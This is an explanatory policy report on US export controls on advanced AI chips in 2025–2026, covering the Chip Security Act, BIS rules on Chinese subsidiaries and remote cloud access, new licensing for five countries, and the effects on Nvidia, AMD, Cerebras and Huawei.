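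The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. Its supporters then tried to add it to the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On December 3, they got the last approval they needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defense bill on December 8. The bill includes the Chip Security Act and two other export control measures, according to *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week. The bill was not yet law on December 9, when its text was due before the House Rules Committee, according to *Förslag till amerikansk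 försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026).

The most detailed terms are in the version that Huizenga offered in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) that June, before the House and Senate negotiated the final text. It would give the commerce secretary a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported data-center chips. Despite the name, the mechanism need not be part of the chip. The secretary could accept any of these:

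- periodic on-site audits or inventories;
- periodic statements from an American company, or another company the secretary considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for;
- timed replies to a landmark server;
- another method that gives "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies. An American cloud company in the UAE might only have to certify its own inventory, while an unfamiliar reseller in Malaysia might have to prove the location of every chip. The secretary could also keep a register of each chip's location and current user.

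The June version would require a mechanism to detect illegal diversion of a chip to an arms-embargoed country or another destination the secretary named. Moving a chip from the UAE to Saudi Arabia without a required license would still be illegal, but the mechanism would not have to detect it unless the secretary had named Saudi Arabia.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) criticized the March version of the bill for calling for "periodic" audits instead of random ones, because owners could prepare for them. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the June version had not changed on this point, and the sampling calculations also depend on owners not knowing when audits will happen.

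Rehman also objected to the long deadlines. If the bill became law in December 2026 with the June timetable, exporters might not have to comply until December 2027, after G42's current approval expires in April 2027.

### Security, privacy, cost and trust

Nvidia has said it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page from the Center for AI Safety, says in response that the bill explicitly forbids them. That overstates the bill's June wording, which says only that the section does not direct the secretary to require a kill switch, a physical change to the chip or anything that would meaningfully weaken its cybersecurity. It does not change the secretary's other powers.

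Locating a chip by timing its reply doesn't require a kill switch or access to the customer's work. It does require software that communicates with an outside server, and attackers might find a flaw in that software. Alphabet reportedly uses something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Alphabet evidently thinks the benefit is worth the risk, but it controls both the chips and the servers, while a foreign buyer would have to trust an American company or the US government.

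Privacy is a stronger objection to a register than to timing-based checks. A list of every chip's location and user could reveal a company's plans, and Gulf governments might not want Washington to have such a list for military data centers. The June version would require the secretary to explain how the rules apply in countries with data privacy laws, and would exempt chips inside the United States.

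Cost is a weaker objection to using signal timing to check where chips are. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run a worldwide network of servers. The higher annual figure is about the price of 370 H100s. Inspections and return requests would cost more per chip checked.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster has since said Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account. The H100 demonstration is strong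 evidence that the basic method is feasible, but nobody has shown that it works reliably on millions of chips whose owners may be trying to cheat.

Buyers might also choose Huawei if they feared that Washington could track or disable their American chips. A promise that the software only reports location may not reassure them, since a later update could add other functions. To address this risk, the June version lets the secretary waive the requirements if foreign competition makes them too damaging and other export powers have not solved the problem. It also calls on the secretary to consider whether buyers should get easier export terms for chips with these safeguards. Easier terms could give a Gulf company facing months of licensing delays a good reason to accept the safeguards.

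### Checking who uses the chips

To learn about use, an auditor needs records from the data center's operator. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits that would calculate how much computing each cloud customer had received:

Total operations = peak operations per second × utilization × seconds of use × number of chips

Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days and uses them at 40% of their peak speed for 16-bit numbers:

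989.5 trillion × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 1,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a tenth of the amount above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities". The calculation could show that a customer had used far more computing than a license allowed. But a customer could avoid notice by dividing its work among several providers that did not share information, and a large total would not identify a company using a false name.

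In February 2026, G42 announced its Assurance Compute Framework, which is meant to show how customers use American chips across Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on secure AI supply chains. It appears to be the voluntary plan that Jacob Helberg of the State Department praised. The framework was still under development when Avellar and Grunewald wrote about it that summer. If it works, it would show how customers use the chips, which location checks cannot do, but G42 would be reporting on the customers it depends on for revenue.

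BIS could make the framework a condition of extending G42's license exemption beyond April 2027.

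## The 2026 rules on Chinese subsidiaries and rented computing

Chinese companies can also get restricted computing power without smuggling, by buying chips through foreign subsidiaries or by renting them. Sales to these subsidiaries had required licenses since 2023. After May 2025, some exporters doubted that BIS still enforced the requirement, and BIS took a year to answer them. The export rules did not cover renting until November 19, 2026.

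### How the subsidiary rule came into doubt

The doubt arose because BIS had moved the requirement. The headquarters rule of October 2023 was originally in Section 744.23 of the EAR and covered both the most powerful chips and a second tier of weaker chips. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved the part about the most powerful chips to Section 742.6, where it became part of a worldwide license requirement. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

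Exporters could read that announcement in two ways. If BIS was ignoring the entire worldwide requirement, a server builder could sell Nvidia's newest chips to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary without a license. If BIS was ignoring only what the Diffusion Rule had added, the 2023 requirement still applied. The first reading is odd because BIS would have kept its controls on the weaker chips, which had stayed in Section 744.23, while dropping its controls on the strongest.

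The Bureau of Industry and Security endorsed the second reading in guidance dated May 31, 2026, which said that its non-enforcement policy did not extend to buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country. Data center operators acting in good faith could keep using and servicing the chips they had "until further notice", and the guidance did not order anyone to switch chips off. Freifeld and Potkin reported for Reuters that the guidance followed an unsigned paper, dated May 29 and circulating in Washington, which warned that "the floodgates have quietly opened".

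### The dispute over whether a gap had existed

A BIS spokesperson told Reuters that the guidance clarified requirements "in place since 2023". Lawyers mostly repeated that account. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes the requirement as fully in force throughout. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) adds that the May 2025 announcement had confused the industry.

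BIS has the better legal argument. Section 742.6 still required a license, and the government's promise not to enforce that requirement did not repeal it or authorize exporters to ship without one.

But officials themselves disagreed about what the policy had been. *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips*, by the Bloomberg reporter Hawkins, described a week of argument inside the administration. According to a version of the story in Profit (2026), officials argued over whether the administration had narrowed the restrictions on China far more than it intended or publicly acknowledged. That version named Alibaba as a company that might have bought servers abroad through the loophole. When asked whether BIS had issued any other written communication confirming the loophole, an official replied that the agency was reviewing its records. Any exporters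 who had written confirmation from BIS would have a much stronger defense than those who had guessed at the policy.

The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* attributes the problem to uneven enforcement of an existing rule rather than a missing rule. That explanation fits the known facts better than either side's account. The legal requirement never lapsed, but it will not stop many sales if sellers believe BIS has suspended it.

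Nobody has published a count of those sales. One source in the chip industry told Reuters that they came to hundreds of thousands of chips. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, wrote that Chinese companies had been buying "very likely at scale". If the industry source was right, subsidiaries may have bought a number of chips comparable to the 466,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China in 2024 and 2025, but that comparison depends on a single unnamed person.

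Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it because the Commerce Department had already imposed the license requirement in a letter. That may well be true of Nvidia's own sales, but the letter did not apply to the server builders and resellers that also sell its chips.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, drew the harshest conclusion from the guidance. Its *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) argues that the guidance suggests American firms had made illicit sales, and it points to a surge in chip orders from Southeast Asia. The guidance mentions no such sales, and the region's data center boom would have raised orders even without Chinese buyers. FDD also traces the subsidiary requirement to the Diffusion Rule, although BIS created the requirement 15 months before that rule. FDD makes a stronger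 case on remedies, because BIS let operators keep running chips that someone might have bought without a required license and announced no new checks for sellers. FDD wanted Congress to investigate and the Commerce Department to start revoking access to unlawfully purchased chips.

McGuire identified a second loophole that the guidance did not close. Earlier rules required TSMC and other contract manufacturers to check that the advanced chips they produced were not for Chinese front companies. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar AI chipmaker end user restrictions undermined by loopholes* explains that BIS had kept a list of vetted customers whom these manufacturers could supply without a license, and had made both that system and the subsidiary requirement part of the Diffusion Rule. The guidance restored confidence only in the subsidiary requirement. A letter to BIS head Jeffrey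 Kessler about the loopholes is also on the Senate Banking Committee's website.

### Why renting a chip was not an export

Rented computing posed a more basic legal problem because BIS had advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and had reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The reasoning is that in an export, something must cross a border, such as a machine, a program or technical information. A customer in Shenzhen who sends data to a server in Dubai and gets an answer back receives none of these. BIS took the same view of software on an American server, as long as foreign users could not download it or otherwise obtain its code.

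This made little difference in 2009. By the time a single data center could train a leading AI model, it let Chinese companies rent the chips that the law kept them from buying.

BIS could already address the problem through license conditions, but only for sales that needed a license. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), when BIS began case-by-case review of certain chips for China itself, it required recipients to screen their own customers so that unauthorized parties could not use the chips remotely.

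The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over foreign persons' remote use of controlled items. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* links the bill's passage in the House to a widespread belief that BIS lacked this authority.

The November 2026 rule works without that bill because it requires a license for moving the chips, based on who will use them, rather than treating renting as an export. A large enough change in who uses chips already abroad also triggers the requirement. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it.

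### The threshold for rented computing

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to get a license to export or reexport advanced AI chips, or transfer them within a foreign country, when it has "knowledge" that they will be used in a data center, wherever located, that will give companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country access to a "significant volume" of computing. The requirement also applies when the companies getting access have their ultimate parent in one of those places or are based in Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China.

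Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000. For an H100, the calculation is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

That is about 95 standard eight-chip servers, worth about $26 million at the H100's release price. It takes fewer newer chips to reach the limit. Nvidia lists the processor in its GB300 systems at 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, without sparsity, which gives a TPP of 60,000.

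| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| GB300 processor | 60,000 | 200 |

Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72 processors, so three full racks would exceed the limit.

A customer just below the threshold can still rent substantial computing power. At 40% of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, 757 H100s running for a year would perform about 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the 10²⁵ in the EU's test for high-impact models. The most advanced projects, however, use tens to hundreds of thousands of chips, so the threshold does prevent Chinese developers from renting clusters that large without a license.

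TPP also measures speed rather than total work. A customer who rents 700 H100s for two years stays under the threshold, while one who rents 2,000 for a week exceeds it, even though the first gets 36 times as much computing.

The new control covers data centers anywhere outside the United States, depending on where their customers are headquartered. Some press reports misstated where it applies. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, wrote that the restrictions apply to data centers in countries under US arms embargoes, but chips going to those countries already needed licenses.

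#### Linked sites and later customers

BIS adds up the computing in "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, so an operator can't avoid the threshold just by spreading one customer over several buildings. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 500 H100s in Riyadh and 500 in Bahrain from the same company. If the sites are linked, their combined 15.8 million TPP puts the operator over the limit. If they run independently, BIS counts each site's 7.9 million separately, and both fall below it. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping Chinese customers' computing separate.

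The control continues to apply after delivery. If a data center bought its chips to serve local banks and later gives Chinese companies access above the threshold, it needs a license for the change, even if its current owner had no part in the original export. The control also covers foreign-built servers with only a small share of American parts, because the usual 25% allowance for such parts does not apply.

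BIS reviews rental applications case by case. This is more lenient than the presumption of denial it has applied to sales of H100s to a Chinese company's subsidiary. BIS can therefore approve a rental it considers harmless, or approve one with conditions on what the customer may do.

#### The exemption for recommender systems

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products and posts that online shops and social media companies show their users, do not need a license. BIS reasoned that they do not pose the same national security threat. The exemption means that Chinese companies with large foreign businesses, such as TikTok's owner ByteDance, do not have to move or shut down these systems.

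It also requires someone to tell one kind of computing from another. The same H100s can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. A data center operator can usually see how many chips a customer is using but not what the customer is running on them, so it may have to rely mostly on the customer's word.

#### The 90-day deadline

Data centers that were already providing Chinese companies with computing above the threshold have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Those that miss the deadline could "face future export restrictions". This threat to their supply of new chips may work well on a cloud company that has to replace its equipment every few years, but it means much less to a company set up to serve a single Chinese customer.

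Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals "contestable". Operators who rented chips to Chinese companies before November can cite BIS's advice in 2009 and 2014 that cloud computing was not subject to the EAR.

### Licenses for five more countries

The rule also requires licenses for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS says present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

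This corrects much of what was wrong with the October 2023 list, since all four main smuggling cases with a known route involved Malaysia. None of those routes went through Brazil. India, the Philippines and Taiwan still have no general requirement. Grunewald and Aird named all three as likely transit countries in 2023, and the alleged Super Micro route ran partly through Taiwan.

Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States can still receive chips in the five countries without a license if the exporter files reports. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping a data center in Malaysia while its local competitor waits for a license. The exemption does not cover the separate control on rented computing, so the American company still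 needs a license to serve a large Chinese customer there.

The country list changed little for the Gulf. Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman were already subject to licensing through group D:4. The UAE had left that group in July, when BIS relied on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement to keep controlling the most powerful chips for Emirati companies outside the approved list. The November rule abolished the worldwide requirement, but BIS said it was adding the five countries to "the current license requirements", which implies that unlisted Emirati companies still need licenses.

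BIS also said it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a move to a more restricted country group. It may also put the foreign companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. For Malaysia or Singapore, import restrictions could cost far more than the trade in diverted chips is worth. The UAE could lose the status it gained in July. BIS has not said how much evasion would trigger these measures, and the US might hesitate to punish a military partner.

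### The formal end of the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule from the regulations eighteen months after announcing that it would rescind the rule. It removed the worldwide license requirement, several license exceptions, and a control on exporting the weights of certain advanced closed models. It kept an exception for manufacturing advanced chips and the provision that makes foreign-made chips subject to US rules wherever they are going.

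BIS wrote that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". That is hard to reconcile with its July announcement that it would keep enforcing the worldwide requirement in the UAE.

The November rule also tightened the checks on contract manufacturers, where McGuire had pointed out a gap in May. TSMC and similar companies must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data center products. The rule leaves them fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the chip's designer or the designer's ultimate parent is in a country that faces a license requirement.

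### Four buyers and one Chinese customer

Suppose four companies each order 1,000 H100s after November 19, 2026. Each order has a combined TPP of about 15.8 million. Each company might serve only local customers or rent all 1,000 chips to a Chinese developer training a chatbot. The developer is not on the Entity List. The table shows whether each sale needs a license in either case.

| Buyer | With the Chinese customer, before November 19 | With local customers only, now | With the Chinese customer, now |
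|---|---|---|---|
| Core42, a UAE-approved company | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Unlisted Emirati company | Yes | Yes | Yes, on two grounds |
| Saudi company | Yes | Yes | Yes, on two grounds |
| Singaporean company | No | Yes | Yes, on two grounds |

Core42's place on the approved list exempts it from the license requirement for the UAE until April 2027, or longer if BIS grants an extension. It does not exempt Core42 from Part 744 of the EAR, which includes the new control in Section 744.24. The new control closes much of the gap left by the July rule, under which it was unclear whether a cloud customer counted as an end user.

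The unlisted Emirati company and the Saudi company needed licenses anyway, so BIS could already ask about their customers and set conditions. But if the Saudi company gets its license in January and signs a contract with the Chinese developer in June, it now needs a new license, whatever the conditions of the first one were.

For the Singaporean company, everything is new. It now needs a license for the purchase and must also account for the rental.

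If the developer rented only 700 chips, with a combined TPP of 11.1 million, the rental would not require a license in any of the four cases, provided the data center had no other customers headquartered in D:5 countries. The Singaporean company would still need a license to buy the chips.

### What a seller has to know

The exporter's duty depends on its knowledge at the time of the transaction. If a new cloud company in Jakarta orders 5,000 chips and says it will serve Indonesian banks, the exporter may have no reason to doubt it. Once the chips are running, only the cloud company knows who its customers are, and it has the duty to apply for a license. The rule thus puts much of the burden on foreign operators, whom American investigators have the most trouble reaching.

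BIS requires exporters, data centers and contract manufacturers to investigate their customers' "direct or indirect ownership or control". A Chinese developer could make its involvement harder to trace by renting through a shell company in Singapore with a local director, or through a reseller that buys computing in bulk. The rule covers such indirect access, but operators can report only the cases they discover.

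Lawyers have described the same difficulty with a separate BIS rule on companies owned by organizations on US restricted lists. Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026) found that no commercial screening tool could add up ownership stakes across those lists. It also warned that European privacy law and China's law against foreign sanctions might prohibit companies from obtaining the ownership information BIS wants. A data center operator in Frankfurt could face the same conflict when it asks a customer to name its shareholders.

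BIS chose a test based on companies, which is easier to apply than one based on nationality, so some arrangements may not need concealment. The test does not cover a startup with Chinese founders and engineers if it actually moves its headquarters to Singapore and has no Chinese parent. It also does not cover Chinese researchers who work for a Saudi university, as some did at KAUST, when they use the university's own machine for its own projects.

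The control also seems not to cover data centers in the United States. It applies to exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, and BIS describes its target as "overseas data centers". Under those terms, a Chinese company could rent H100s in Virginia without triggering a license requirement, although American authorities could investigate the provider much more easily than one in Malaysia.

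### Splitting the work

A developer can also rent from several unconnected providers. Ten of them could each supply 700 H100s, 7,000 in total, without any of them crossing the threshold.

Separate data centers are a poor substitute for a single cluster when training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. If the developer connected the sites closely enough to overcome this, the sites might count as linked. Splitting the work is much easier for running finished models, because each copy can answer users independently, and for the many smaller experiments that go into developing a new model. The threshold is therefore better at preventing a big training run than at limiting how much computing Chinese companies use overall.

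BIS's wording also leaves unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all customers together. In some places it refers to access for "an entity" and in others to access for "companies". If the threshold applies to each customer, a data center could rent 500 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies. If it applies to all of them together, the second such customer would put the data center over the limit. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on how BIS adds up computing.

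### Enforcement and reactions

BIS would need billing records, customer files or an audit of computing use to detect a violation of the rental rule, and foreign companies hold most of this information. BIS gets some information from the monthly reports on American companies, and more from license applications in the five countries. It can also make access to such records a condition of a license. But its enforcement unit was overburdened in July, according to Kessler, and the rule has since added five countries and a new category of offense to its workload.

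The way the administration made the rule surprised specialists. In March 2026, the Commerce Department was drafting broader rules on AI chip exports. A White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect what President Trump had said on the subject (*Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House*, 2026). In November, BIS (2026) announced that the National Security Council and the Treasury Department had directed and written the remote-access rule. In Stan's article, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

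The Commerce Department put the rule into effect without prior public comment, citing the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Morrison Foerster wrote that the industry had expected only some of the changes, and that the others would have major implications for a broad set of companies. It advised them to consider raising their concerns with BIS, which is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. Data centers with large Chinese customers will then have 29 days left to obtain a license, whether or not BIS has answered the comments.

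## What the controls were expected to do to chipmakers, and what happened

Nvidia told investors in August 2023 that the Middle East license requirement would not have an "immediate material impact" on its results, and AMD reportedly expected none on its revenue. Results since then support both expectations. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $13.5 billion when it disclosed the requirement to $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026. The controls on China cost chipmakers much more than the controls on the Gulf, but company reports often combined the two, so the Gulf's share is hard to isolate.

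### What Nvidia told investors

Nvidia gave two reasons for its lack of concern. In a statement quoted by Nellis and Cherney, it said the requirement "doesn't affect a meaningful portion of our revenue", a claim about the size of the Middle Eastern market. In its filing, according to DIGITIMES, it also cited "the strength of demand for our products worldwide" and on that basis expected no immediate material impact even from further restrictions. If other customers were waiting for the same chips, Nvidia could lose even some large orders without much effect on its revenue.

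Nvidia was more pessimistic about the long run in its filings. It warned that export controls could lead foreign customers to design American chips out of their products, help foreign competitors, and eventually shut Nvidia out of all or part of the Chinese market. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings were not forecasts, but they show how a control that cost little in 2023 could become expensive later.

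### What the regional figures left out

Most of Nvidia's $13.5 billion in revenue that quarter came from the United States, China and Taiwan. All other countries combined accounted for 13.9%, or about $1.9 billion, and Nvidia did not say how much of that came from the Middle East. The $120 million order for KAUST, the Saudi research university, would have been less than 1% of the quarter's revenue.

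Gulf sales could have exceeded the $1.9 billion, because Nvidia sorted revenue by where it sent the bill. If an American server builder bought the chips and sold the finished machines to Riyadh, Nvidia could record its sale under the United States.

Chips billed to Singapore are often used elsewhere. In the quarter that ended in July 2025, Nvidia earned $10.1 billion from customers invoiced in Singapore, up 80% in a year, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia said the products were "almost always shipped elsewhere" and that US-based customers had placed 99% of the orders for controlled data center chips billed there. Singapore's billings are therefore a poor measure of the number of chips in the country. Nvidia's statement is weaker evidence against diversion, because a customer's home country does not determine where the servers end up. Super Micro, for example, is based in the United States,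 and its co-founder is awaiting trial on smuggling charges.

### How a license requirement can cost a seller money

A chipmaker loses an order when the US government refuses a license. It can also lose one when the license is delayed, since AI chips age quickly and a buyer who waits a year may want the next model or a competitor's product. Some customers may also avoid American chips because they fear that the US government will change the terms after they have built a data center around the chips. Rivals then gain revenue to spend on their next chips, and programmers who write software for rivals' chips make them more useful to later buyers.

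None of this has to reduce sales while chips are scarce. Suppose a company can make 100,000 chips in a quarter and a new control blocks orders for 20,000. The loss depends on how many orders it had to begin with:

| Orders before the control | Orders left | Chips sold | Sales lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 130,000 | 100,000 | None |
| 110,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 |

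In the first row, the company sells the blocked chips to someone else on its waiting list. This was close to Nvidia's position in 2023, when Verdict described a chip shortage caused by rising demand. In the last row, every blocked order is a lost sale. The same control can cost a chipmaker almost nothing during a boom and a lot a few years later, once factories have caught up with demand.

The calculation also assumes that other customers want the same chip. Other customers did want the H100s bound for the Gulf, but not the slower chips that Nvidia designed only for China. This difference explains much of what happened next.

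### The China controls in Nvidia's accounts

In November 2023, a month after BIS published its longer country list, Nvidia warned that sales to China and other restricted destinations would "decline significantly". *Nvidia warns that sales to destinations like China* (King, 2023) reported that investors were cool toward Nvidia's results, even though data center revenue had risen 279% in a year. Nvidia said the restricted destinations had recently provided 20% to 25% of its data center revenue. That share of the quarter's $14.5 billion is $2.9 billion to $3.6 billion.

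The figure combined China with Vietnam and the Gulf states, so it can't be used to estimate what the Middle East requirement cost Nvidia. Nvidia expected growth elsewhere to more than make up for the decline, and it did. Total revenue rose from $18.1 billion to $22.1 billion in the following quarter, while China's share of data center sales fell to a mid-single-digit percentage.

Restrictions on the H20 cost Nvidia more, because few customers outside China had reason to buy this slower chip. When the Trump administration required a license for it in April 2025, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mainly for inventory it no longer expected to sell. The charge equaled about 2% of Nvidia's $215.9 billion in revenue for the fiscal year. Nvidia's adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell from 75.5% to 71.3% that year, and the charge accounts for about half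 of the drop.

The US government soon allowed H20 sales to China again, but they did not recover. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, told investors in November 2025 that "sizable purchase orders never materialized", according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). She blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China.

Elsewhere, Nvidia's customers still could not get enough computing power. TrendForce, citing press accounts of the same results, reported that cloud capacity was sold out and that even Nvidia's older chips were fully in use. It also reported that Nvidia was "disappointed" that it couldn't ship its Blackwell chips to China.

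Critics of the industry take these results as proof that the controls did little harm. Nvidia's revenue grew 65% in the fiscal year of the H20 charge. For the quarter that ended in October 2026, it reported more than double the revenue of a year earlier and a gross margin of 74.8%. The margin shows no sign of the price cuts that Nvidia would probably have made if it had needed to find new buyers for unwanted chips.

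The industry replies that growth can hide a large loss. In 2025, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, valued the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year and said Nvidia's share of the advanced chip business there had fallen from 95% to zero. Even if TSMC could not have made $50 billion worth of extra chips at once, Nvidia might have ordered more capacity in advance had it been sure of the Chinese market. Its accounts would not show that loss. But the controls were meant to prevent the sales Huang wanted, so the value of those sales to Nvidia is a cost of the policy rather than evidence that it failed.

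### What the Gulf was worth

The Gulf orders that the US government has publicly approved are small compared with these numbers. In November 2025, it allowed G42 and Humain to buy a combined 70,000 chips. At the H100's release price, those would cost about $2.4 billion, or 2% of Nvidia's revenue in its latest reported quarter. The approved chips are newer and presumably cost more, but even at twice that price they would not have changed Nvidia's annual revenue much.

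Sources described larger plans to Reuters in 2025, under which the UAE would import 500,000 chips a year. At the same price, those chips would cost $17 billion a year, about 8% of Nvidia's revenue in that fiscal year. Licensing probably delayed a good part of this business. But the Gulf companies also had to build the data centers and find the power, and the two governments were arguing over investment, so the license requirement cannot explain the whole gap between plans and deliveries.

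While chips were in short supply, Nvidia could sell those held up for Abu Dhabi to an American cloud company instead, so a delay did not necessarily leave it with unsold chips. Delays hurt the Gulf buyers more, because they had buildings and staff ready for the hardware.

### AMD and Cerebras

AMD's results follow the same pattern on a smaller scale. Its data center revenue nearly doubled from $6.5 billion in 2023 to $12.6 billion in 2024, the first full year after the October rule. Its clearest loss again came from a chip made for China, the MI308, which was its counterpart to the H20. AMD recorded about $800 million in charges in 2025 after the US government restricted the chip.

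In May 2025, AMD also announced a plan with the Saudi company Humain to invest up to $10 billion over five years in 500 megawatts of AI computing. This would make Humain a much more important partner for AMD than for Nvidia. But AMD's top chips needed the same licenses as Nvidia's, and Humain was buying from both companies, so the deal doesn't show that the controls pushed Humain away from Nvidia.

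Cerebras had far more at stake than Nvidia. When the Californian company applied to list its shares in September 2024, it disclosed that G42, an Emirati customer, had provided 83% of its revenue in 2023 and 87% in the first half of 2024. G42 accounted for a negligible share of Nvidia's revenue.

Yet the license requirement did not cut off that revenue. Cerebras and G42 put their first large supercomputers in the United States, where G42 could use them without the chips leaving the country. A separate US review of G42's plan to buy a stake in Cerebras affected the company more, delaying its share listing until officials cleared the investment in March 2025. By January 2026, Cerebras had signed a computing deal with OpenAI worth more than $10 billion, which made it less dependent on the Gulf.

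A chipmaker's exposure to the Middle East rule therefore depended much more on who its customers were than on its size. A young company that relied on a single Gulf buyer had reason to fear a rule that barely affected Nvidia's financial results.

### American suppliers without a waiting list

Nvidia is an unusual company to judge export controls by. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, compared a wider group of American suppliers, whose Chinese customers had come under US export controls, with otherwise similar companies. The affected suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% around the announcements, a combined loss of about $130 billion in market value. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also declined.

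The suppliers tended to end relationships with Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not cover. The economists found no evidence that supply chains moved back to the United States or to friendly countries to replace those relationships. This is what one would expect from the table of orders for companies with spare capacity, which have no other buyers waiting when they lose one.

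The study supports the industry's claim that controls can harm American companies, but it examined controls on Chinese customers, not licenses for the Gulf. Share prices also reflect investors' expectations, which may be wrong. An investor who sold Nvidia in October 2023 because of the new rule would have missed one of the largest rises in stock market history.

Some earlier forecasts were much more pessimistic. In 2020, Boston Consulting Group estimated that a complete ban on selling semiconductors to China would cost American chip companies 37% of their revenue within three to five years. The US did not impose such a ban. Its controls cover a small set of advanced chips, and most ordinary chips remain legal to sell. The forecast also did not include the growth in demand from the AI boom that followed. The fact that these losses did not occur is therefore weak evidence of what a complete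 ban would have done.

### Huawei in the Gulf and in China

Huawei was the obvious supplier if Gulf buyers were going to replace American chips. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had approached potential customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but was offering only a few thousand of its older Ascend 910B chips and had not completed a sale.

An Ascend 910B has roughly a third of the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so 3,000 of them would match about 1,000 H100s. The approval G42 received in November 2025 covered the equivalent of more than 70,000 H100s. A Gulf government could have used Huawei's offer to bargain with Washington, but the offer was too small to support a large AI industry.

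Huawei lacked the supply to export much more. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most or all of them within China. Kessler was defending his own agency's controls, and the TSMC silicon that CNAS counted would have been enough for several times as many chips. But even if Huawei made more, it would have had little to export, because its 6% share of the world's AI chips, by Epoch AI's estimate, did not satisfy Chinese demand.

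In the UAE, G42 promised to give up Huawei's equipment for American chips, the opposite of the shift Nvidia had warned about. That could change if Huawei began to produce enough chips to supply foreign customers on a large scale.

The industry's case is much stronger for the Chinese market. Huang argued for years that the controls would encourage Chinese alternatives and shut American companies out. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese-made chips dominated their home market by August 2026. Customers who had depended on Nvidia were paying Chinese designers, who could use the money to improve their products.

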